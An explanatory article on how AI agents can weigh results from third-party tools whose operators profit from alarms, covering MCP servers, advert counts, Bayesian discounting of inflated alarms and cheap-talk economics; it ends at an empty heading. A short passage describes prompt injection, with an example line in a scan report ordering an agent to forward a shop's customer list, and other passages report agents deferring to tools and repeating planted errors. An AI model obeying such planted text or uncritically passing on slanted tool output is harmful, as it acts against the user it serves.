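# How AI agents should weigh tools run by companies with something to sell

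## How a tool operator's interests reach an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps. It can call tools, which are outside programs or services such as a search engine, a security scanner or a hotel booking service. Many tools belong to companies other than the one that built the agent, and some of those companies earn more when a tool reports a problem, describes it in alarming terms or recommends a paid upgrade. The agent therefore has to judge how far to believe such a tool. It may see only the text the company chose to send, so it may not know what the company sells, as a driver would when a garage recommends new brakes.

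### Agents, tools and operators

A language model cannot inspect a website's settings or look up tonight's room prices by itself, so the software around it supplies a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs and a *tool description*, a short text explaining what the tool does and when to use it. When a tool looks useful, the model writes a request with the inputs filled in, and the software sends it. The result, called the *tool return*, is added to the text the model reads before its next step, which may be another call or an answer to the user. The *tool operator*, the company or person who runs the tool, writes the description and decides what the tool returns.

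A common way to make these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its *Specification* (2025) describes it as an open protocol for linking language-model applications to outside data and tools. An operator sets up an MCP server, a program that lists its tools on request and answers calls to them. The protocol's page on tools calls them "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own initiative, but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, in *Ads for Agents* (2026), contacted 332,130 server addresses and found 101,363 that would list what they offer without a login. Together, these servers offered almost 1.2 million tools.

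There are too many tools for anyone to pick through by hand, so AI companies have set up *tool directories*, lists of third-party tools that they review and offer to their users. Anthropic's is the Connectors Directory ("connector" is its word for an MCP server that a user can add to Claude). Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it under a "Community" label. Reviewers try out every tool in a connector only for the "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that even this review is not a security audit, and the operator can change the tools afterwards. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage and takes no payment for recommending them. That rules out one way for money to influence an agent, but it doesn't settle how the operators make their money.

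### How operators earn

Some tool operators charge a subscription. Anthropic notes that a service a user connects to Claude may require its own paid plan. Other operators give the basic tool away and charge for an upgrade, or sell repairs for the problems it finds. Operators that earn commissions usually do so through affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys through them. An operator can also sell advertising space in the results its tool returns.

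Some of these sources of income give the operator a stronger incentive to skew results than others. A repair business gains from every fault its scanner reports. A commission rewards the operator for naming the shop that pays best, whether or not it sells the best product. Subscriptions create a mixed incentive, because customers may wonder what the fee is for if they never see a problem, but may well cancel if they see false ones every week.

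Of the ways operators earn money from tools, only advertising and commissions have been counted reasonably well, and so far both are rare in tool returns. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of one or the other on 579 of the open servers (0.57%). They identified 173 advertising networks aimed at agents and chat apps, but on about half of the 226 servers whose returns contained adverts, the operator had inserted them without a network, mostly as unlabelled affiliate links. The true share may be higher, since the researchers could not examine anything behind a login. Their count also excludes self-promotion, such as a scanner advertising its own operator's repair service.

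### Four points of entry

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent whether her website is secure, and the agent finds a free security scanner whose operator sells repairs. The operator's interest in selling repairs can affect which tool the agent calls, what the tool finds, how serious the results make the problem sound, and what the operator urges the agent to do next.

A tool's operator can influence an agent before any scan takes place, because the operator writes the description, which is much of the information the model has when it chooses a tool. An operator could describe a scanner as "Checks a website for known vulnerabilities", but "The most thorough scanner available; use whenever the user mentions a website" will bring in more business if models respond to it. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured how descriptions written by providers shift a model's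 choice of tool, and acknowledged that providers could use the same measurements to capture more agent traffic. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar such wording from the directory for ChatGPT, but agents can also use tools that no directory lists. Price may also favour the seller, since an operator who sells repairs can afford to give the scan away, while one with nothing else to sell has to charge for it.

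An operator's interests can also affect what a tool finds. Someone decides which checks a scanner runs and how sensitive each one is, and an operator who repairs outdated software has a reason to look hard for it. Product search is a close parallel. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) describes a search service that ranks certain products higher to raise its own revenue. The paper observes that such services have little incentive to adopt the remedies researchers have proposed, because the bias is often profitable.

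The adverts a tool returns can also depend on how ready the user seems to spend. Pouryousef and colleagues sent repeated queries to 171 tools that return adverts and measured the overlap between two sets of adverts from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. The overlap fell by 0.40 when they kept the subject but changed the intent, usually by adding a wish to buy.

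The operator has even more freedom in how it words a finding. If a shop's website runs an old software library, a scanner can report this as "update available" or as "CRITICAL: customer data at risk". An *inflated alarm* is a problem that an operator reports, or describes as more serious than the facts warrant, because doing so helps a sale. How much weight the agent should give any alarm depends on how often the scanner raises one for a sound website, and the scanner's output is unlikely to include that rate.

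A person who ran the scan on the operator's own web page would probably see the price list beside the warning, but an agent sees only what the operator includes in the tool's output. Of the adverts that Pouryousef and colleagues collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or a reason the advert was selected. Even when an advert has a label, the model receives it as more text and may not pass it on to the user.

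Finally, an operator's interests can reach an agent through advice in a tool's return. The scanner's return might end with a link to a checkout page or a line urging the agent to call the operator's repair tool at once. An agent can act on that within seconds, and it has good reason to take suggestions in returns seriously. Under the Model Context Protocol, for instance, an error message should contain feedback that the model can use to correct its request and try again. A model that ignored all such hints would fail at ordinary work. Links are even harder to judge, since 64.9% of the advert links in *Ads for Agents* concealed where they led, most of them behind a redirect on the operator's own site.

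A tool can be slanted toward reassurance as well as alarm. An advertising platform might offer a connector that reports how well a company's adverts on that platform perform. The platform would profit from overstating the results, because satisfied advertisers spend more.

A tool can also mislead an agent without anyone at the operator intending it. In *Preventing Incentive Leakage in ChatGPT App Integrations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an app builder calls the usual goals of such products (conversion, engagement and retention) legitimate. But the builder worries that they influence an assistant's reasoning through default settings, the order of options and the way an app frames them, "even unintentionally". For example, a company that tests two wordings of a scan report and keeps the one that sells more repairs can end up exaggerating the problem without anyone deciding to.

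### Malfunction, attack and sycophancy

A false alarm is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because tools also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to sales. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) give the example in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* of outdated hints from tools that nobody maintains. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that a search tool can pass on plausible errors from its sources. They found that agents often repeat planted errors that serve no seller, sometimes after questioning them in their own reasoning. An agent may therefore repeat a sales pitch because it tends to repeat what tools return, not because it is especially susceptible to sales pitches.

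Commercial slant differs from malfunction in that its errors lean in one direction. A website scanner without this slant misses some faults and invents others, while a slanted one errs mostly in the direction that brings in repair work. An agent can't detect this pattern from a single result. It would need many scans of websites whose true condition is already known, which it rarely has in the middle of a task.

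Commercial slant is easier to distinguish from a criminal attack, at least in clear cases. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to turn the agent away from its user's task by planting instructions in text the model will read, such as a line in the scan report ordering the agent to forward the shop's customer list. With commercial slant, the agent still tries to secure the website, but it works from a distorted picture of the website's condition. Waqas and colleagues similarly distinguish hijacking an agent's goal from feeding it a false premise that it fails to check. Because a slanted report may contain only findings, a filter that looks for out-of-place commands will let it through. The distinction is less clear when a tool's output urges the agent to call the operator's own repair tool, because that is both an instruction and a sales pitch.

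*Sycophancy* usually means pleasing the user, as when a model agrees with a customer's mistake or praises a poor essay. It can also affect how an agent reports what its tools return. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of training methods for agents, mentions an agent that presents only the tool results that fit the user's view. An agent that accepts a tool's inflated alarm does nearly the opposite, since it adopts the tool's information without filtering it, possibly at the user's expense.

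Strictly defined, sycophancy does not cover an agent's deference to a tool. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift by the model toward that cue and a resulting loss of independent judgement. A scanner's output contains no cue from the user. Waqas and colleagues use "sycophancy" when a misleading claim comes from a user and "compliance" when it comes from a tool.

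Researchers have already stretched the term "sycophancy". *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) applies it to agents that agree too readily with other agents in a debate, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) to agents that echo their own stored notes. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) use "structural sycophancy" for models that tilt business advice toward the bonus of the chief executive they report to, without any pressure from that executive. Calling an agent sycophantic toward its tools stretches the term again. It still fits in that the model gives up a judgement it could have made for itself. The usual explanation, that training on human approval rewards agreement with people, fits less well because a tool such as a scanner gives no approval.

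Stretching the term *sycophancy* to cover tools makes its meaning less clear. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, though they differed widely on which behaviours count. Two benchmarks compared in the paper measure such different things that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one and the least sycophantic on the other. *Deference* is the safer term for tools. It means accepting what a tool returns without weighing it against other evidence, and it implies nothing about whom the model is trying to please.

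One part of the sycophancy research applies to tools almost unchanged. Ye and colleagues describe subtle forms in which a model favours the user's leaning by selecting evidence or leaving out alternatives, without saying anything false. An operator can slant a tool's output in the same way. Suppose the scanner reports three things: the shop's website uses an old version of a software library, that version has a known security flaw, and criminals have exploited the flaw elsewhere to steal customer data. All three may be true, in which case an agent that checked each one separately would confirm them all. But if the website never uses the part of the library that contains the flaw, and the report leaves that out, the owner pays for an urgent repair she does not need.

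## How much an alarm from an interested source should change a belief

Suppose the shop owner's agent uses a malware scanner to check the machine that runs her website. The scanner's operator sells repairs, and the scanner reports an infection. To decide how far to believe the alarm, the agent needs to know how common infections are and how often this scanner raises an alarm about a clean machine. It can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how likely an infection is. The figures below are invented for illustration.

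### From 50% to 5%

Suppose 500 of 10,000 machines (5%) are infected. An honest scanner that catches 95% of infections raises 475 correct alarms. If it also raises alarms on 5% of the 9,500 clean machines, that adds 475 false ones, so a flagged machine has a 50% chance of being infected. The chance is no higher because clean machines outnumber infected ones 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

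The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the scan, the odds of infection are 1 to 19. The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is the probability of an alarm if the machine is infected divided by the probability of an alarm if it is not. Here that is 95% divided by 5%, or 19. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1.

If the operator turns a share *s* of the scanner's clean results into alarms, regardless of whether the machines are infected, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is (0.95 + 0.05*s*) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95*s*). At *s* = 0.6, 5,430 of the 9,050 clean results become alarms, and only 15 of those are for infected machines. There are now 6,380 alarms, of which 490 are correct, so a machine with an alarm has a 7.7% chance of being infected.

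| Share s of clean results turned into alarms | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Chance of infection after an alarm | Chance of infection after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 17% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | (no clean results) |

Even a little inflation makes alarms much less reliable. Turning one clean result in ten into an alarm adds 905 alarms to the original 950 and roughly halves the chance that any given alarm is correct. At s = 1 the scanner raises an alarm about every machine, so an alarm leaves the agent's belief at the original 5%. *Trusting Expert Consensus*, an essay on when non-experts should defer to specialists, recommends as a rule of thumb discounting opinions that you could have predicted from information irrelevant to their truth. The rule applies here because anyone who knew that the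 operator sells repairs and always raises an alarm could have predicted this one without a scan.

Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, describe political sources in much the same way. In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a fully biased source gives whichever answer suits its side. The scanner behaves like the fully biased source with probability s, and otherwise like a good but fallible expert.

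### Why a clean result keeps its force

The agent can believe a clean result from the scanner with s = 0.6 as firmly as one from the honest scanner. Of the 3,620 clean results the operator let through, 10 were for infected machines, or about 0.3%. The honest scanner's rate was also about 0.3% (25 of 9,050). The rates match because inflation removes the same proportion of clean results for infected machines as for sound ones.

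The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, measure a source's reliability as 1 − q/p, where p is the chance that the source makes a particular report if the report is true, and q is the chance if the report is false. They note that a source's reliability for one report can differ from its general reliability. By their measure, the scanner's clean results score 0.95 at any s below 1, while the score for its alarms falls from 0.95 to 0.37 as s rises from 0 to 0.6.

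An agent that kept a single trust score for each tool would lose this distinction. At s = 0.6, the scanner gives the right answer for 41% of machines. If the agent applied that 41% accuracy to both alarms and clean results, a clean result would raise its estimate of infection from 5% to 7%, when the estimate should fall to 0.3%. Young and de‐Wit make a similar point about a politician who has defended a string of their party's disastrous policies. A listener who only marks the politician down as unreliable would expect them to condemn a successful policy, when they will actually praise it. In two experiments with British participants, Young and de‐Wit found that claims were more persuasive when they went against the source's known leaning.

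A clean result stays as informative as before only if the operator adds false alarms without regard to whether a machine is infected. An operator that charges a flat fee might prefer to "repair" uninfected machines, since there is nothing to fix. If it could tell which machines were uninfected and turned 60% of their clean results into alarms, while leaving missed infections alone, a clean result would mean a 0.7% chance of infection. If it turned 95% of them into alarms, the chance would be slightly over 5%, and the agent would learn nothing useful from a clean result.

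Missed infections may leave faint traces, so an operator that wants more alarms may relabel those borderline scans first. Suppose it relabels as alarms 90% of the clean results from infected machines and 60% of those from sound ones. A clean result would then mean only a 0.07% chance of infection, but an alarm would still mean just a 7.8% chance. If the operator instead profits from reassurance, as an advertising platform does when it reports on its own adverts, the agent should discount good news and take bad news at close to full value.

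### When the repair is worth buying

Suppose the repair costs $300 and prevents a $2,000 loss if the machine is infected. An owner who wants the lowest expected cost should buy it when the chance of infection is above 15%, which is 300 divided by 2,000. At a 50% chance, the repair prevents an expected loss of $1,000, but at 7.7% it prevents only about $154, which is less than its price.

The break-even point is an s of about 0.25, so the agent does not need a precise estimate of s. It only needs to know whether the operator inflates more or less than a quarter of its clean results.

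If the owners of all 10,000 machines acted on every alarm from the honest scanner, they would together spend $285,000 on repairs to avert losses of $950,000. With the s = 0.6 scanner, they would spend $1.9 million to avert losses of $980,000, and would have been better off never running it. The operator would sell more than six times as many repairs as with the honest scanner. An operator that expects owners to notice may choose a lower s, but treating s as a fixed share leaves out such effects of strategy and reputation.

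### Second opinions

After an inflated alarm, the obvious next step is to run a second scanner. If it is honest and its errors are independent of the first scanner's, an alarm from it raises the chance of infection from 7.7% to about 61%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.4%. Either result is enough to decide whether to buy the repair. An owner who skips both the second scan and the repair faces an expected loss of $154. With the second scan, her expected cost is about $43 before the price of the scan, which reflects a 12% chance of paying for a repair and a small chance that the scan misses a real infection. The second scan is therefore worth buying at any price up to $110.

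Much of this value depends on the scanners being separate. Suppose the second operator is honest but reads the same detection data as the first. An alarm from the second then shows that the first scanner's real result was also an alarm. The chance of infection is 50% rather than 61%, because the first alarm adds no information to the second. A clean result shows that the first operator inflated its result, and the chance drops to 0.3%. A second reading of the same data can thus remove the effect of inflation, but it can't correct errors in the data. Sharing data weakens a second alarm more when both operators are honest, because an independent alarm would raise the chance from 50% to 95%, while a shared one leaves it at 50%.

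Philosophers disagree about how much a source adds when it is not independent of another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised the idea that a novice should settle a dispute by counting the experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle about non-independent sources behind Goldman's argument holds in general. The honest scanner with borrowed data gives Coady's view some support, because it depends heavily on the same data as the first scanner and still provides the agent with important information.

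A shared sales interest does more harm. If the second operator also sells repairs and inflates 60% of its clean results, its alarm raises the chance of infection only from 7.7% to 11.6%, even if its data are its own. That is too low to justify the repair, and the agent would need seven such alarms in all to get past 50%. If one company runs both scanners and inflates the same machines in each, the second alarm adds nothing. Asking a second, independent seller can still be useful, because it has a 35% chance of returning a clean result, which would lower the chance of infection to 0.4%.

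The agent could also run the first scanner again. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is fully reliable with probability r and otherwise gives a positive report at random with probability a. They show that a second positive report from a new, independent instrument is stronger evidence than a repeat from the old one whenever 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is less than 1. A repeat can be stronger only if an unreliable instrument would seldom give positive reports, because repeated positives then suggest that the instrument is working. A scanner suspected of inflating alarms has a high value of a, and once a reaches one half, the report from the independent instrument is always stronger evidence.

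Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that this model treats unreliable sources as randomisers and considers only full independence. Both criticisms matter for tools. A seller's errors tend to go in one direction, which a high value of *a* captures only roughly, and two scanners may share a supplier of malware signatures but differ in everything else.

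Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, studied how people respond to sources that are partly dependent on each other. When one source made an unlikely claim, participants trusted it less. Their trust recovered as further, apparently independent sources agreed, then fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school. The participants were told about this connection, but an agent that sees two tool names and two descriptions may have no hint that the same parent company owns both tools.

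### Learning how far a tool inflates

So far the agent has known s, but in practice it has to estimate it. Suppose it thinks the operator is equally likely to be honest or to inflate 60% of clean results. An alarm is then evidence about the operator as well as the machine. The inflating scanner flags 64% of machines and the honest one 9.5%, so a single alarm should raise the agent's suspicion of inflation from 50% to 87%, which makes the chance of infection only 13%. If the agent instead gave equal weight to the chance of infection under an honest operator (50%) and an inflating one (7.7%), it would get 29% and mistakenly buy the repair.

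A good track record can quickly restore an alarm's value as evidence. If the agent scans a machine it knows to be sound, an inflating operator is 12.4 times as likely as an honest one to report an alarm, and an honest operator is 2.5 times as likely as an inflating one to report a clean result. Three clean results on such machines cut the probability that the operator is inflating from 50% to 6%. An alarm about the owner's machine would then mean a 37% chance of infection, which is enough to justify the repair.

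Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish learning about a source by comparing its reports with known outcomes from learning about it by how well a report fits what the listener already believes. An agent can often do only the second. According to *Knowledge through social networks*, someone with no track record for a source can either assume a moderate reliability, say 66%, or judge the source by how plausible its claims sound.

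People judge a source by how plausible its claims are. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed participants claims attributed to a nurse or to a drug addict, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants believed reliable sources more, and they also lowered their opinion of a source that said something unexpected.

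Merdes and colleagues tested whether revising trust in a source makes beliefs more accurate. They simulated agents that received ten reports from a source and revised their trust in it as they went. They compared two models, one by Bovens and Hartmann and one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, with an agent that held its trust at 66%. All three were about equally accurate. None did well when the source was wrong more often than right, because agents that began with mild trust took a consistent stream of false reports as confirmation. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can determine a source's reliability without a record of past successes and failures.

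Someone who can see many scans, such as the company behind a tool directory, can partly get around this. A scanner with share s raises alarms on 9.5% of machines plus s times the remaining 90.5%. If 64% of a large and ordinary sample get alarms, s is about 0.6, and this estimate doesn't require checking the condition of any machine. But the sample may not be ordinary. People tend to scan machines that already misbehave, so a high alarm rate may reflect the customers more than the operator. In the simulations, too, giving Olsson's model the true base rate improved its assessment of the source, but did much less for the accuracy of its beliefs.

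Whether a source agrees with others is also evidence of its reliability. In an example from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, two witnesses report a white ball and a third reports a black one. All three were initially equally likely to lie. After all three reports, the probability that a witness saw what they reported is 83% for each of the first two and 76% for the third. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* builds on the related idea that reports that fit together can be a sign of reliable sources, even when their fit does not make the reports themselves more probable.

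Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when their reports are specific. *Testimony* (2003) discusses cases where an unlikely story from several independent witnesses is more credible than a likely one would be, because they are unlikely to have all made up the same story by chance. Similarly, two unconnected scanners that name the same obscure piece of malware are more convincing than two that both report "threats found". An operator that invents alarms can weaken this evidence by always naming common malware.

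A further alarm from the same tool may even lower an agent's belief that something is wrong. In the instruments model, suppose a scanner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable one reports each symptom it checks for 90% of the time, whether or not the symptom is present. Each symptom occurs on 30% of infected machines and 10% of sound ones, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the machine is infected. The first reported symptom raises that belief to 54.5%, but a second from the same scanner lowers it to 52.3%. The two reports also reduce the agent's trust in the scanner from 50% to 18% and then to 6%, and this loss of trust outweighs the second symptom's evidence of infection. Bovens and Hartmann find that the effect is most widespread when the instrument is probably unreliable and prone to positive reports, and the symptoms are weak evidence. A free scan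 that reports 14 vague problems fits that description well.

### Inferring the discount from motives

Even if an alarm has no track record, the agent can still consider what the tool's operator stands to gain. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) presents a three-equation model of how much a listener should believe a speaker who may care about the listener, their own reward, or both.

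The first describes what the speaker wants. For each action *a* that the listener might take, the speaker adds up the listener's reward, weighted by λ, and their own, weighted by 1 − λ:

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

At λ = 1 the speaker is purely altruistic, and at λ = 0 purely selfish.

The second describes what the speaker is likely to say. The speaker imagines a trusting listener who hears the statement *u* and takes action *a* with probability π(a | u), and favours statements that lead such a listener to actions with a high joint reward:

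P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp( β × Σₐ R_joint(a) × π(a | u) )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding statement.

The third is Bayes' rule for a listener who knows all this. Such a listener works backwards from the statement to the rewards that would have led someone to make it:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

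The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward and the speaker's benevolence. If the listener is unsure of the speaker's reward or of λ, the calculation averages over the possible values.

These equations apply to the scanner's operator if it knows the machine's true condition and expects the owner to follow its advice. Suppose the owner gains 1 from repairing an infected machine or leaving a sound one alone, the operator gains 1 from any repair, and β is 10, the value Oktar and colleagues use in their simulations. Before the advice, the probability of infection is 5%. Advice to repair leaves it at 5% if λ is 0, and raises it to 9.5% if λ is 0.5, to 31% if λ is 0.6 and to nearly 100% if λ is 1. If the operator's gain doubles while λ stays at 0.6, the probability after the advice is only 5.6%, because the larger fee is enough to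 explain the advice, which is then little evidence of an infection.

The follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), compared the model with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 626 Americans read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card case, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. Average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a crude rule that subtracts the incentive from the adviser's benevolence fitted the overall ratings slightly better, so the high correlations are weaker support for the model than they appear.

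The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the subtraction rule by aligning the adviser's rewards with the customer's. For example, the card's bonus was now split between them. A bigger bonus made people believe the recommendation more, as the model predicts, while the subtraction rule predicted the opposite. A large fee alone is therefore no reason for an agent to doubt an alarm. If the operator earned its fee only after an independent check confirmed the infection, a higher fee could make its alarm more credible.

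The experiments use short written scenarios and study what people do. The model is also incomplete as a guide to what an agent should do, because it explains bad advice by motive and doesn't cover a well-meaning scanner that makes mistakes. The agent would have to add the error rates separately. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, have since compared language models against the three equations.

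### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Collins and colleagues favor a Bayesian view in which the source of a claim often counts as evidence, because how much a report supports a claim depends on how likely the report would be if the claim were false. An old objection is that judging an alarm by its source is an *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Critical thinking textbooks list this as a fallacy, and what a tool's operator sells has no effect on whether a machine is infected. Collins and colleagues describe how this tradition has softened, so that many of its writers now accept some arguments from the source as reasonable.

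The objection is still right about two things. First, the operator's interest is not evidence that the machine is uninfected. Even at s = 1, the chance of infection after an alarm is 5%, the same as before, and an agent that concluded "they sell repairs, so there is no infection" would commit the fallacy. Second, the source matters less once the agent can check the evidence itself. Merdes and colleagues distinguish a doctor who says that a patient has a disease from one who passes on a blood result that points to it. If a scanner returns the name and location of a malicious file, and the agent can open the file and confirm what it is, the operator's motives matter little to that finding.

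The operator's interests can affect what it leaves out. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. An agent that receives this kind of report has to ask how easily the operator could have compiled an equally alarming list of true findings about a sound machine. If the operator could do so for most machines, the list has a likelihood ratio close to 1, just as an invented alarm would.

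Some listeners go further than discounting a distrusted source and treat what it says as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues mention the used-car dealer whose praise for one car persuades the customer that the other is better. Treating a scanner's alarm as evidence that a machine is uninfected would make sense only if the operator raised alarms more often about uninfected machines than about infected ones. If the operator didn't change the results for infections the scanner missed, it would have to turn about 95% of the clean results from uninfected machines into alarms to reach that point. A motive to sell repairs is far from enough to show that the operator does this.

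Dismissing the scanner outright is an error too. Wu and colleagues note that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal works when some sources are reliable and others deceptive. An agent that ignored everything from the inflating scanner would throw away its clean results, which are as good as an honest scanner's. It would also ignore some alarms that should change the owner's decision. If an infection would cost her $5,000 instead of $2,000, the $300 repair is worth buying whenever the chance of infection is above 6%. The inflated alarm raises that chance from 5% to 7.7%, so the repair becomes worth buying.

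## When a seller's advice still carries information

The calculations so far treated the share of clean results that an operator inflates as fixed. But the operator chooses this share and can change it as agents learn to read its reports. If agents start to discount the word "critical", the operator can switch to a stronger one. An operator that profits from every repair and loses nothing from false alarms would report a problem with every machine, so the value of a seller's advice depends on what deters the seller from raising false alarms. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with mechanics, doctors and stock analysts in mind.

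### Talk that costs nothing

The basic model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Someone with private knowledge sends a message that costs nothing and that nobody can check, and a listener acts on it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, works through the standard case, which carries over easily to the scanner. The severity of a fault, m, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (ruinous). The operator knows m and the agent doesn't. After reading the report, the agent settles on a judgement, y. It wants y to equal m, while the operator wants y to be higher by an amount b:

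Agent's loss = (y − m)²

Operator's loss = (y − m − b)²

If b = 0.1 and an agent believes whatever figure it gets, an operator that finds a fault of severity 0.3 will report 0.4. An agent that knows this will subtract 0.1, so the operator will report 0.5, and so on without end. The agent therefore can't rely on exact figures, though it can still rely on a few broad grades.

With two grades, "minor" and "serious", split at severity a, the agent reads each grade as the midpoint of its range, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. The split is stable only if an operator whose fault lies exactly at a doesn't mind which grade it gives. Its preferred reading, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which gives a = ½ − 2b. At b = 0.1 the split is at 0.3, and the agent reads the grades as 0.15 and 0.65. For a fault of 0.3 the operator would like a reading of 0.4, and both grades miss that by 0.25.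 For a milder fault it prefers "minor", because 0.15 is closer than 0.65 to the reading it wants.

A smaller b leaves room for more grades, each wider than the one below it by 4b.

| Operator's bias b | Most grades possible | Split points | Reduction in the agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

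When b is 0.25 or more, the split point falls to zero and the report conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every stable outcome, the report reveals only which of a limited number of ranges the truth falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

At b = 0.1, "minor" covers less than a third of the scale and "serious" covers the rest, so a "minor" rating from someone who sells repairs is more precise than a "serious" one. Jiang describes a similar result by Morgan and Stocken, in which stock analysts who may or may not share their investors' interests can credibly report bad news about a stock but not good news.

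The operator's bias also hurts the operator. At b = 0.1 its expected loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the agent could rely on its exact figures. The operator can't reduce this loss by promising to be honest, because the promise is also cheap talk.

These figures are the best case. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that there is always another stable outcome, in which the listener ignores every message. If an agent ignores the scanner, the operator has no reason to grade faults carefully, and the agent then has no reason to use the grades. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that the most informative outcome was the natural one to expect, and later work has given that some formal support.

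The model also assumes that the operator cares how bad the fault is. For example, it may not want to rebuild a machine over a trivial problem and then deal with an angry customer. If the operator wants the sale however minor the fault, its unverifiable advice about whether to buy carries no information, whatever the price.

Even then, a seller can give useful advice about *which* repair to buy. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, earns the same on either, and knows what each is worth to the buyer. The value of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. A repair firm that earns the same on every job could likewise be believable about which of two faults to fix first. But the seller would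 do equally well by naming the worse good, so a slightly higher profit on one of them might decide what it recommends.

An agent with two biased advisers can sometimes get better information by punishing disagreement. Suppose the agent asks two repair firms how severe a fault is and treats any mismatch as a sign that nothing is wrong. If each firm expects the other to report the truth, each does best by reporting it too. This requires firms that never make mistakes, since two honest but fallible firms would often disagree, and the agent would then ignore real faults. It also fails if the firms settle on the same exaggeration.

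### Claims that can be checked

A year before Crawford and Sobel's paper, Grossman and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, assumed instead that the seller may withhold information but cannot lie, and reached a much more hopeful result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two approaches as the main traditions in the theory of direct communication.

Suppose an operator can attach proof of a fault's severity or attach nothing. If all operators attached nothing, the agent would assume the average severity, 0.5, so any operator with a fault worse than that would gain by showing proof. The agent would then infer that the faults of operators who stayed silent were below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so operators with faults above 0.25 would show proof too. This continues until only operators with nothing to show stay silent. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect that any product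 information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product, which for someone selling repairs means that the machine doesn't need one.

If a scanner reports an infection without a file name, a location or a log, and its operator could easily have supplied them, the agent should suspect that no such evidence exists. An operator with an independently audited false-alarm rate of 2% has good reason to publish it, so agents could assume that an operator that publishes no rate does worse.

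The argument fails at its first step if nobody checks the tool's return, because the operator can invent the proof. The agent also has to know that the operator has the evidence, since a crude scanner may flag suspicious behaviour without being able to name a file. Finally, the agent has to notice what is missing, and if the operator never put a field in the return, there is no blank to notice.

Most tool results mix claims an agent can check with claims it can't. An agent with access to the machine can check a named file, but it can't verify the word "CRITICAL". How much of a report can be checked depends partly on the agent's own effort, and an operator that expects agents to open the file has less to gain from making one up.

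### Repairs that nobody can judge

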